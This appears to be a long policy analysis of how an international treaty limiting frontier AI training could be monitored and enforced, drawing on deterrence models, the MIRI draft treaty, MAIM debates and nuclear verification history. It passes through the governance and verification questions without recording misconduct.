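The risk of detection can deter a state from cheating in secret. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, define a *covert adversary* as a party that is willing to cheat only if nobody catches it. They think this describes many businesses, politicians and diplomats. Their protocols guarantee that honest parties will detect cheating with at least a chosen probability, the *deterrence factor*. This takes much less computation than making cheating impossible. In one protocol, one side prepares several copies of an encrypted calculation and the other opens all but one to check them. Three copies, with a similar precaution for the inputs, give a 50% chance of detection, and ten give about 90%.

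If *p* is the probability of detection and *C* the cost of the penalty, cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > expected gain.

A state's expected gain from cheating depends on whether it can keep what it gained after being caught. If the gain is *G* and the probability of detection is *p*, the expected gain before any penalty is (1 − *p*)*G* if the state loses the gain when caught, and *G* if it keeps it. Aumann and Lindell compare letting a cheat keep its gain to letting a bank robber keep the money. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on supply-chain fraud, derives the minimum penalty needed to deter cheating as (1 − *p*)*G*/*p* if the cheat loses the gain, and *G*/*p* if it keeps it.

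A state that gains a strategic lead by cheating can benefit from it every year. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), which studies collusion, proves that when one breach continues to bring gains, the penalty must cover the discounted sum of all later gains. Suppose a forbidden model is worth $10 billion a year to a state, and the state values each year's gain 5% less than the previous year's. The penalty would then have to cover $10 billion ÷ 0.05, or $200 billion.

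| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a single $10 billion gain: cheat loses it / keeps it | Penalty needed for $10 billion every year: cheat loses it / keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 billion / $100 billion | $1,800 billion / $2,000 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion / $20 billion | $200 billion / $400 billion |
| 90% | $1.1 billion / $11 billion | $22 billion / $222 billion |

Suppose a state would gain $200 billion by cheating, and the worst available penalty would cost it $100 billion. Even certain detection would not deter it if it could keep the gain after being caught. If it would lose the gain, the same penalty is enough once the chance of detection exceeds 67%. Taking away the forbidden model may therefore deter cheating more than better monitoring would. But a model's weights are easy to copy and hide, so the surest way to deny a state the model is to stop the training run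 before it finishes.

A decisive lead would be worse than the table suggests, because a state with one might be able to prevent the others from punishing it. The formula also assumes that the state calmly weighs gains against penalties. *ECO/CPO-DAG* notes that risk aversion strengthens deterrence. But a government that expects to lose a war may accept almost any penalty.

### Is there time to act?

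*Breakout time* is how long a state that leaves or breaks the agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability. Detection is useful only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < breakout time.

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 3,200 hidden chips for 90 days. If an informant reported the site on day 60, five days for an explanation, one for access and perhaps ten for the inspection would bring the process to around day 76. The other states would then have two weeks to agree on a response and carry it out before the run finished. If training methods became three times as efficient, the state could train an equally capable model in 30 days, finishing a month before the informant's report.

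Gan models how this margin shrinks during a pause. One country starts six months behind the other, and both keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and below about 6.9 months the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of cooperation. In Gan's example, the agreement reaches that point 18.9 months into the pause.

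Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the two countries had equal computing power but the follower was six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the beginning. Gan took several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the dates are illustrations, not predictions. But the result raises a concern about the group's plan, which includes a five-year pause.

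In Gan's model, the margin shrinks because computing power grows, and a treaty can limit that growth. For this reason, the MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production. Keeping large clusters in declared facilities would also make them easier for other states to disable.

### Comparing the responses

Baker and colleagues list possible responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, the withdrawal of security guarantees, reciprocal non-compliance and attack. Some of these could affect a training run much faster than others.

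| Response | Could it stop a run already under way? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender of chips | Yes | The violator has to cooperate |
| Ban on chip sales and cloud access | Only if the run uses foreign data centres | The violator keeps the chips it has |
| Economic sanctions | Probably not in time | They also hurt the states that impose them |
| Loss of shared AI benefits or security guarantees | Probably not in time | Works only on states that depend on them |
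| Matching the violation | No | Restarts the race |
| Cyber sabotage | Possibly | May fail or provoke retaliation |
| Military attack | Yes, if the attacker knows the site | May start a war |

Matching the violation is the most credible threat because, as in Gan's game, the other state is better off carrying it out. But it is a poor remedy if the parties signed because they feared that a race could kill everyone, since carrying out the threat would endanger them too. Cutting off the violator's access to new chips and cloud computing is less risky and could slow its next project, but a violator with a large stockpile of chips could still finish its current one.

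### Force under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft allows *Protective Actions*, which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. A state may take them if it has credible evidence that another state or group is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Unauthorised training above the limits counts as such an attempt, so an ordinary violation could be enough. Except in emergencies, states must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

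A state may act without the council's permission, but it must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action or treat it as aggression, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues cite attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implicit one and lets states write limits on its use. But the draft bases the right to act early on self-defence under the UN Charter, and states have long disputed how far that right extends before an armed attack.

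A party may leave the treaty after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or, under supervision, make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it remains subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond the precedents they found. A state that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has little reason to meet them.

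### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance even without a treaty. A state that built superintelligence might use it to dominate the others or might lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten them. The paper calls the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, states would strike before a rival succeeds, as they have against Iran's nuclear programme.

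Critics at the research organisation RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well try. That would make the penalty in the inequality close to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face increasingly severe attacks. They also make the weaker claim that, even if MAIM doesn't deter a determined state, it can slow the state or push it towards less dangerous methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes deterrence as promising but more likely to slow AI progress than to halt it permanently.

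Another dispute is over how much warning states would have. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such proposals assume states can monitor progress towards superintelligence and intervene before it is too late. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that once AI systems take over AI research, they might reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if they could verify them. They name fully automated AI research as one red line, but do not think every red line must be precise. They note that no rival has shut down the US power grid by cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring nuclear retaliation.

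A state could also attack too early because its intelligence was wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race. They recommend agreed escalation steps, regular talks and verification to reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers protected their projects well against sabotage, only missile threats would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that MAIM could match nuclear deterrence, partly because the victim of sabotage may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat works whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. But the saboteur still has to know that its target was breaking the rules. Treaty monitoring could provide that evidence, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification.

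### States that never join, and companies

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China alone stopped advancing AI, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Their MIRI draft therefore tries to discourage countries from staying outside. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and would need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other. Non-members could still rent chips in members' monitored data centres, although the coalition could end this access too. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include export controls on AI chips, and only the MIRI draft covers cloud access by non-members.

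These measures would work best against countries that cannot make their own chips. They are harder to apply to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot easily join a treaty between states because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling Taiwan's role on its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

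The draft also permits Protective Actions against non-members. Non-members have not promised to tolerate such attacks, so attacking one could start a war even if every member considered the attack lawful.

Companies would not be parties to the treaty, so each government would have to pass laws against forbidden training and research and punish those who broke them. Governments have done this before. In 1998, for example, the United States passed laws that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to private firms. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third, each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work within its jurisdiction.

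A government that discovered a forbidden run would have to halt and report it. This would help inspectors tell a company's crime from a state's violation, since a government that reports a run promptly is less likely to be behind it. This would be harder if the company worked for the army, or if the government had good reason to know about the run but did not investigate.

### Could penalties bind a nuclear-armed great power?

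Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block an order to inspect or penalize it, because both sit on the Executive Council, which needs consensus to issue such orders. The other country could then act alone under the article on Protective Actions, but it would be attacking a nuclear power.

Past attacks on Iraq and Iran offer little guidance on the use of force, because neither country had nuclear weapons at the time. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea did not give up its programme. Sanctions on the United States or China would cost the rest of the world far more than sanctions on North Korea did.

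The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia later announced that it would no longer observe the limits either. If a great power broke an AI treaty, the most plausible response is that other states would also match the violation.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they leave out of their draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Either arrangement would allow a penalty without a military attack, but a government would have to give its rival or another state power over computers that its economy and army might depend on.

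Without such an arrangement, penalties could make cheating less attractive to a great power but could not force it to stop. The treaty would depend on that power preferring it to a renewed race, and on its rivals discovering any breakout early enough to catch up.

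## Who would run the monitoring, and who would check them?

Two rivals could inspect each other, a few AI powers could run the monitoring together, or an international agency could do it for every member state. All three arrangements could use the same network taps and proofs, but they differ in who makes the decisions and who controls the cryptographic keys. Some keys sign permissions, such as a chip's licence or approval for new software on a tap, and others decrypt records.

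| | Two rivals | Small group of AI powers | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets thresholds? | Both governments, by agreement | A council of members, with technical advice | Member states, by vote |
| Who holds the keys? | Each side holds one, and both must act | Several members, an agreed number of whom must act | The agency, alone or with several states |
| Who sees the data? | Each side's inspectors | Joint inspectors, who may report to all members | The agency's inspectors; governments mostly get conclusions |
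| Who declares a violation? | Each side for itself | The council | A board of member states |
| Who can block a decision? | Either side | Any member, if the council needs consensus | A large enough group of states |

These are typical versions, and a treaty could mix them.

### Inspectors at each other's gates

The best-known case of rivals inspecting each other is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, describes how American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Rivals who inspect each other need no new organisation, and each has a reason to behave, since the other can expel its inspectors. But if one accuses the other of a violation and the other denies it, no third party can judge the evidence.

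Two governments also cannot monitor chips in third countries on their own. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size. It calls the two-country arrangement a simplification, because a real system would need help from other states that host chips and cloud services. It also argues that a country expecting its lead to last would have little reason to join, since early warning would make the lead less valuable.

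### Rules from Vienna and The Hague

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which, according to AMC Insights, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has about 100 inspectors.

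At the IAEA, a board of 35 countries decides by majority vote whether a state has broken its inspection agreement. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and under a consensus rule either could have blocked the finding. But the board can only refer such a case to the UN Security Council, where both can veto sanctions.

The OPCW makes inspections hard to block. When one state demands a challenge inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither state may vote. The inspected state can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must then try to show in some other way that it is complying. States can also reject individual inspectors in advance.

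Neither agency has direct power over companies. In March 2026 the OPCW published a report on how AI could make chemical weapons easier to design. But Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that national regulators oversee companies and an International AI Agency monitor the regulators. This would take fewer international inspectors, but the agency would depend on regulators who may answer to the government it suspects of breaking the agreement.

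### The council in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose a small Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, and an agency called the Coalition Technical Body. The council would appoint a Director-General to run the agency for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss that person at any time. Council members would pay the regular budget. Other states could join the council's debates if invited, but could not vote.

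The technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and either power could veto them. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council might also get the power to disable chips remotely if nobody could verify what they were doing.

Scher and colleagues argue that this structure allows quick decisions. But the veto favours whichever power wants weaker limits. If training methods improve sixfold each year, a one-year deadlock has the same effect as raising the cap sixfold. The parties could reverse this by writing a schedule of falling caps into the treaty and requiring consensus to stop it.

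A council with only two members could not copy the OPCW's inspection rule unchanged, because the rule excludes the accuser and the accused, and nobody would be left to vote. The council would need more members before it could judge either of the two states that matter most.

### What the monitors could be asked to verify

The June 2025 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board lists what outsiders could verify now or soon. The list includes the amount of computing power and how it is divided, where the chips are, where training data came from, and whether developers followed agreed procedures for safety tests. The board says current methods cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings. A monitoring body could therefore confirm that a developer ran the tests, but not that the model is safe.

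The brief also outlines a reporting system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. Hardware checks could come later, though the experts' estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The brief does not address the political questions or represent the UN's position.

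In November 2026, the legal scholars Martin and Kelly argued in the online journal *Just Security* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China (*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*). Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, which outsiders could verify, report on and independently audit. Compared with a cap on training, the proposal also covers deployment and gives independent auditors a role. It would be better suited to a treaty that lets AI development continue under conditions than to one that stops it.

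### Could the monitors abuse their position?

Nearly all the computing the taps recorded would be lawful. In Cankaya's design, foreign verifiers receive only hashes, so they could not read customers' conversations. The customers' own government may be the greater danger, because the data centre has to keep the original traffic, perhaps for years, and the police or intelligence services could demand it for purposes unrelated to the treaty. Deleting the traffic sooner would reduce this risk but rule out later rechecks.

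Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and somebody could control it. People who doubt either claim will want safeguards that are worth having even if that claim is false.

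Inspectors might also steal secrets. Under the MIRI draft, the site would log their access to code and data, and they could not take storage devices away. But the technical body would share information about declared training runs with the American and Chinese governments, so a company's commercial details could still reach a rival. The UN brief suggests doing the most sensitive calculations in neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together, though a spy who got into one might find several countries' secrets there.

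A recent American case shows how much a shutdown power can do. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to switch them off for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 30 June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Pentagon had been in a public dispute with the company since March over limits on how its models could be used. So little was published about the order that outsiders could not rule out a political motive, though none of this proves there was one.

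Rasser argues for an agency established by law, with a standard procedure, proportionate measures and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. The consensus rule in the MIRI draft would protect the United States and China in a different way, because the council could not disable either country's chips without that country's consent. Other countries would not have this protection.

### Armies, latecomers and small companies

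Governments will want to exempt their armed forces. The MIRI draft does not exempt them, but it allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members may think this unfair. The nuclear agreements are a precedent for exempting more, because they let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel naval reactors.

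Exempting all military chips would be dangerous under a low cap. At the speed assumed earlier for hidden sites, 10,000 exempt chips would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. They would need eight years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so a treaty with a very high cap could tolerate some exempt chips. The best reply to the generals is that a cap only requires inspectors to count computation, not to learn its purpose.

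Rules on what military AI does would be much harder to check. INF inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) notes that a model's weights and code give no comparable sign of whether it will escalate a conflict. Disputes over biodefence also contributed to the failure of talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, according to War on the Rocks. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is probably the most serious historical objection to international agreements restricting AI.

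Countries outside the council may see the treaty as a way to keep them behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons, has drawn this complaint for decades. The MIRI draft would favour the two leaders less, since they would have to stop too, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as a drawback. But the leaders would keep their vetoes, and if the limits ever ended, the states with the most chips would start ahead.

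The IAEA's board offers a partial solution. It reserves 13 of its 35 seats mainly for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. A more radical answer is an international monopoly, in which a single joint organisation would develop advanced AI and everyone would have to trust it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* says a monopoly would require less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty.

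Large companies could shape the rules to keep competitors out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI published a complete framework for US regulation of frontier AI on 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. Imbue, a smaller AI company with its own interest in the matter, complains in *Towards guardrails, not guidelines* that incumbents have too much influence over AI policy. Under a treaty, the lists of approved models and training methods would be an obvious target for such influence, because a company that helped to write the approval criteria would know how to meet them.

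Exempting small developers, as the MIRI draft does below 10²² FLOP, would help keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Fist and colleagues would also avoid any regulatory apparatus likely to have that effect. Letting the companies set the rules would not solve this, because safety pacts between competitors can create antitrust risks. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses those risks.

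### A key in five parts

Splitting a key among several holders prevents any one of them from using it alone. Suppose inspectors encrypt their detailed findings, and the parties want to open them only in a serious dispute. They could divide the decryption key among the United States, China, India, Switzerland and the agency's director so that any three can open the findings. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979:

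1. A computer creates a curve such as f(x) = 12 + 5x + 2x². The key is 12, and the other two numbers are random.
2. Each holder gets the height of the curve at one point from x = 1 to x = 5. These heights are 19, 30, 45, 64 and 87.
3. Any three points determine the curve. The holders of the first three calculate 3 × 19 − 3 × 30 + 45 = 12.
4. Two points are not enough, because for every possible key there is a curve through both of them.

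Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key. If devices check a permission repeatedly, as they would a chip licence, it is safer for each holder to sign separately, because then nobody ever assembles the complete key.

If a thief had a 10% chance of stealing each share, independently of the others, the thief would have a 0.9% chance of getting at least three. Two holders could also lose their shares or refuse to cooperate without blocking the rest. But if three holders were close allies, the split would offer little protection against them.

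Four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the United States, and four exclude China. Either country might accept being outvoted on opening a file, but probably not on switching off its data centres. The parties could instead require the agreement of both countries and one other holder, which would restore the two vetoes.

### Other limits on the monitors

*Disclosures fixed in advance* limit what inspectors can learn. If a data centre undergoes 3,000 checks a day and each reports only "pass" or "fail", the results can reveal at most 375 bytes a day. That is still enough to smuggle out a 256-bit encryption key, so the inspected party also needs to know how the checking program produces its results.

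Publishing the code would let each state's experts examine that program and compare its hash with that of the copy in the auditing environment. Cheats could read the code too, but they could not learn from it which records the verifier would pick.

*Expiry dates* force the monitors to justify their powers again. The INF Treaty allowed inspections for 13 years. But any state whose consent is needed for renewal can end the monitoring by refusing. It may be better to set short terms for intrusive powers, such as workplace surveillance, and let the chip register continue.

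*Appeal* would give a company or state the written reasons for an order and a hearing before judges who do not sit on the council. The training run would have to stop during the appeal because it might otherwise finish before the ruling. The judges would therefore need a short deadline and the power to award compensation.

The inspected party should also keep its own copy of the log of what inspectors opened, so that the inspectors cannot erase evidence of their own misconduct.

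### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. War on the Rocks explains that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not technical calculations. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

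Cryptography cannot settle that kind of dispute. A proof can show that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, but governments have to decide whether 10²⁴ is the right limit and whether a 95% chance of catching a violation is enough. They also have to decide whether armies must comply, which countries get a vote, and whether a shutdown was meant to prevent a disaster or to hurt a competitor.

Better technology may even prolong the argument. According to War on the Rocks, AI tools will make inspectors better both at detecting violations and at deducing secrets from the same data. Governments would restrict the data to protect those secrets. That would leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty could use to demand more inspections.

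## How long would it take to build monitoring that rivals trust?

Specialists guess that inspectors could start counting AI chips within about a year of a political decision, and that monitoring what a rival's data centres compute would probably take two to five years of serious work. Nobody has yet built a complete system that experts could try to break. Nuclear arms control provides firmer evidence because it has a record going back to 1958, when states began negotiating over how to monitor nuclear tests.

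### Thirty-eight years to a test ban

The United States and the Soviet Union had both changed their positions on test ban inspections before they argued over seven or three. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961 and said the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev accepted inspections again in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, but no more than two or three a year. The United States came down to ten and then seven. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many they needed.

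The American government worried that the Soviet Union could conceal underground explosions below five kilotons. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* noted that advances in seismology had already made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted, but better instruments did not settle the dispute. The negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for inspections. They then reached agreement in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but according to the National Security Archive it also made underground testing routine. An AI treaty that covered only what inspectors can check today might similarly push dangerous work into whatever it left out.

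In 1976 seismologists in an international Group of Scientific Experts began to design a shared monitoring network, and they worked on it for twenty years, as Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna describe in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. The group's third large trial reached full operation on 1 January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That treaty's network detects radioactive particles and sound waves in air and water, as well as seismic waves. Ringdal (1996) called seismic monitoring the most developed of these four technologies, largely because of the group's work. He was the group's scientific secretary, so he is not a neutral judge, but the group had tested a working system before the treaty existed.

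The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, 38 years after the talks began. Thirty years later it had still not entered into force, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026).

Engineers did not need all of that time. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, although technology has also limited it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, took effect only in 1990, after American and Soviet scientists had measured explosions at each other's test sites. Panda and McKeon therefore recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Twenty years is a poor forecast for AI monitoring, but the seismologists' experience is a reason to start before governments are ready to sign.

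### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors trying to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead have the same difficulty as inspectors in a data centre. The radiation that identifies the warhead also carries information about its design. American laboratories responded with *information barriers*, devices that take a detailed measurement but show the inspector only a result, such as a green or red light.

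Brookhaven National Laboratory's version, CIVET, connected a sensitive gamma-ray detector to a computer with no permanent memory, so switching the computer off erased the measurement. Sandia National Laboratories built TRIS, which recorded the radiation pattern of a warhead that both sides accepted as genuine, compared other warheads with it, and showed the inspector only whether they matched.

Both devices depend on electronics that two rivals have to trust. The country that owns the warhead fears a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green for a fake. The two sides can take apart a randomly chosen copy of the device, but that does not prove the one in use is identical. The owner also won't let the inspector take home a device that has measured a warhead, in case it has stored secrets. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built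 an information barrier around a 1970s processor of the kind used in the Apple II. They chose it because nobody making such chips at the time would have thought of sabotaging warhead inspections, though somebody could have altered the chip since.

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method that takes the measurement without electronics. Neutrons pass through the warhead into gel-filled detectors, where they leave bubbles that people can count. Suppose a genuine warhead would produce 600 bubbles in one detector.

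1. The owner secretly puts 400 bubbles into the detector beforehand.
2. After the measurement, the inspector counts about 1,000.
3. The owner has prepared every other detector to reach 1,000 too, so the counts reveal nothing about the design.
4. If part of the warhead were missing and only 500 new bubbles appeared, the total would be 900. Chance normally changes a count of 1,000 by about 32, so a shortfall of 100 would stand out.

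The owner could prepare a set of detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect warhead and which to use on one known to be genuine. A dishonest owner has a 50% chance of passing once, but only a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. The 2014 paper simulated the method, and a team including Glaser and Goldston later tested it on metal objects. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm warheads.

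Cankaya's glass splitter for network taps also replaces a suspect processor with something both sides can examine, but it cannot replace the computers that repeat an AI calculation. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. They suggest that rivals could jointly make simpler monitoring chips in an older type of factory. That would help with the taps, but not with the AI chips in the auditing environment.

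### Three kinds of nuclear agreement

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compared how well monitoring has worked under three kinds of agreement.

- *Non-proliferation treaties* commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. States declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors check the accounts.
- *American and Soviet or Russian arms limits* relied on satellites. Under some of them, the two sides also exchanged lists of weapons and inspected each other's bases.
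- *Test bans* rely on sensors, including an international network of 300 stations.

The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure and has detected the few known serious violations. This record is encouraging but not conclusive, because it would not include a violation that nobody found.

Early nuclear inspections were weaker, concentrating on declared sites and repeatedly missing undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. Governments discovered the extent of its programme in 1991, which persuaded them to strengthen the system, but they didn't approve the new inspection rules until 1997. If an AI treaty took six years to close a similar gap, training methods could become 729 times as efficient in that time, even at the slower estimate of 3x a year.

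Baker is cautiously optimistic about rules on large training runs. He thinks that with enough preparation, the difficulties would shrink to a level that states have managed before. For example, the locations of data centres may be secret, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. By his rough calculations, the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for non-proliferation.

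He recommends developing secure and affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing its users' secrets, and building a limited monitoring system now, with legal powers that let governments expand it quickly. Every strong nuclear monitoring system grew out of a weaker one. Non-proliferation inspectors started with research reactors, and the two superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A chip register could be a similar first step, and it would not require better cryptography.

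### Can more monitoring make agreement harder?

Mark Daley of Western University in Canada is less confident that the secrecy problem will shrink. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, he points out that a missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from other industry, while one data centre may serve customers, researchers, spies and soldiers at once.

His test case is the agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Developers, cloud companies and the owners of large clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare their narrow reports with the chip inventory and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would forbid undeclared runs but set no limit on declared ones, so it is much less demanding for either side than the MIRI draft.

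Even daily reports of each company's total chip use could reveal a lot. A sharp fall after 90 busy days would suggest that a large training run had finished, and together with job advertisements and satellite images it might show when the next model was due. Companies could report every three months instead, but then a 90-day run could finish before the secretariat received any figures, so the other government would probably ask to return to daily reports.

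Better analysis would make this dispute worse, because it reveals secrets as well as violations. The company would have to consider what future tools could extract from reports its rival had kept.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit any doubt that remains. Daley's example from the test-ban debate is *cavity decoupling*, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The danger was real, but its size depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity, and other signs that the test would leave. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions that most favoured a cheater and argued that any remaining risk was too much. Opponents of a compute cap could do the same with every possible way around it.

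Daley wants monitoring to be *filterable*, meaning it separates the evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but says it is still conjecture that this would work against a state.

His argument is strongest against regular reports and sensor readings, and weaker against a proof or sealed check that gives only an agreed yes or no, because better software can't extract much from so little data. Such proofs and checks are among the least mature methods, so the first years of monitoring would depend on the methods that leak the most information.

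### What is ready?

Two sets of estimates show how much development the technology still needs. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms. "High" means that they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. Their time estimates include implementation and assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

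Harack and colleagues published three main findings in July 2025:

- States could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some agreements would require large investments in equipment.
- Technical and political barriers would make some activities very hard to verify, especially the use of AI in weapons and other mobile devices.
- Research and policy work done now could reduce the cost and security risks of later agreements.

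They judged that states could already verify a project in which they pool AI resources, but could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute. They thought five years of serious effort would make that possible, even if developers learned to train models efficiently across many small sites. They also expected that introducing equipment outside the AI chip would be much quicker than introducing new features inside it, perhaps taking only several months of focused work.

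The table compares these estimates with the results available in 2026. "Usable now" means the method needs no new invention, not that inspectors already use it.

| Method | Grade in 2026 | Earlier estimate | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Usable now | High, under 1 year | Investigators have yet to locate most existing chips |
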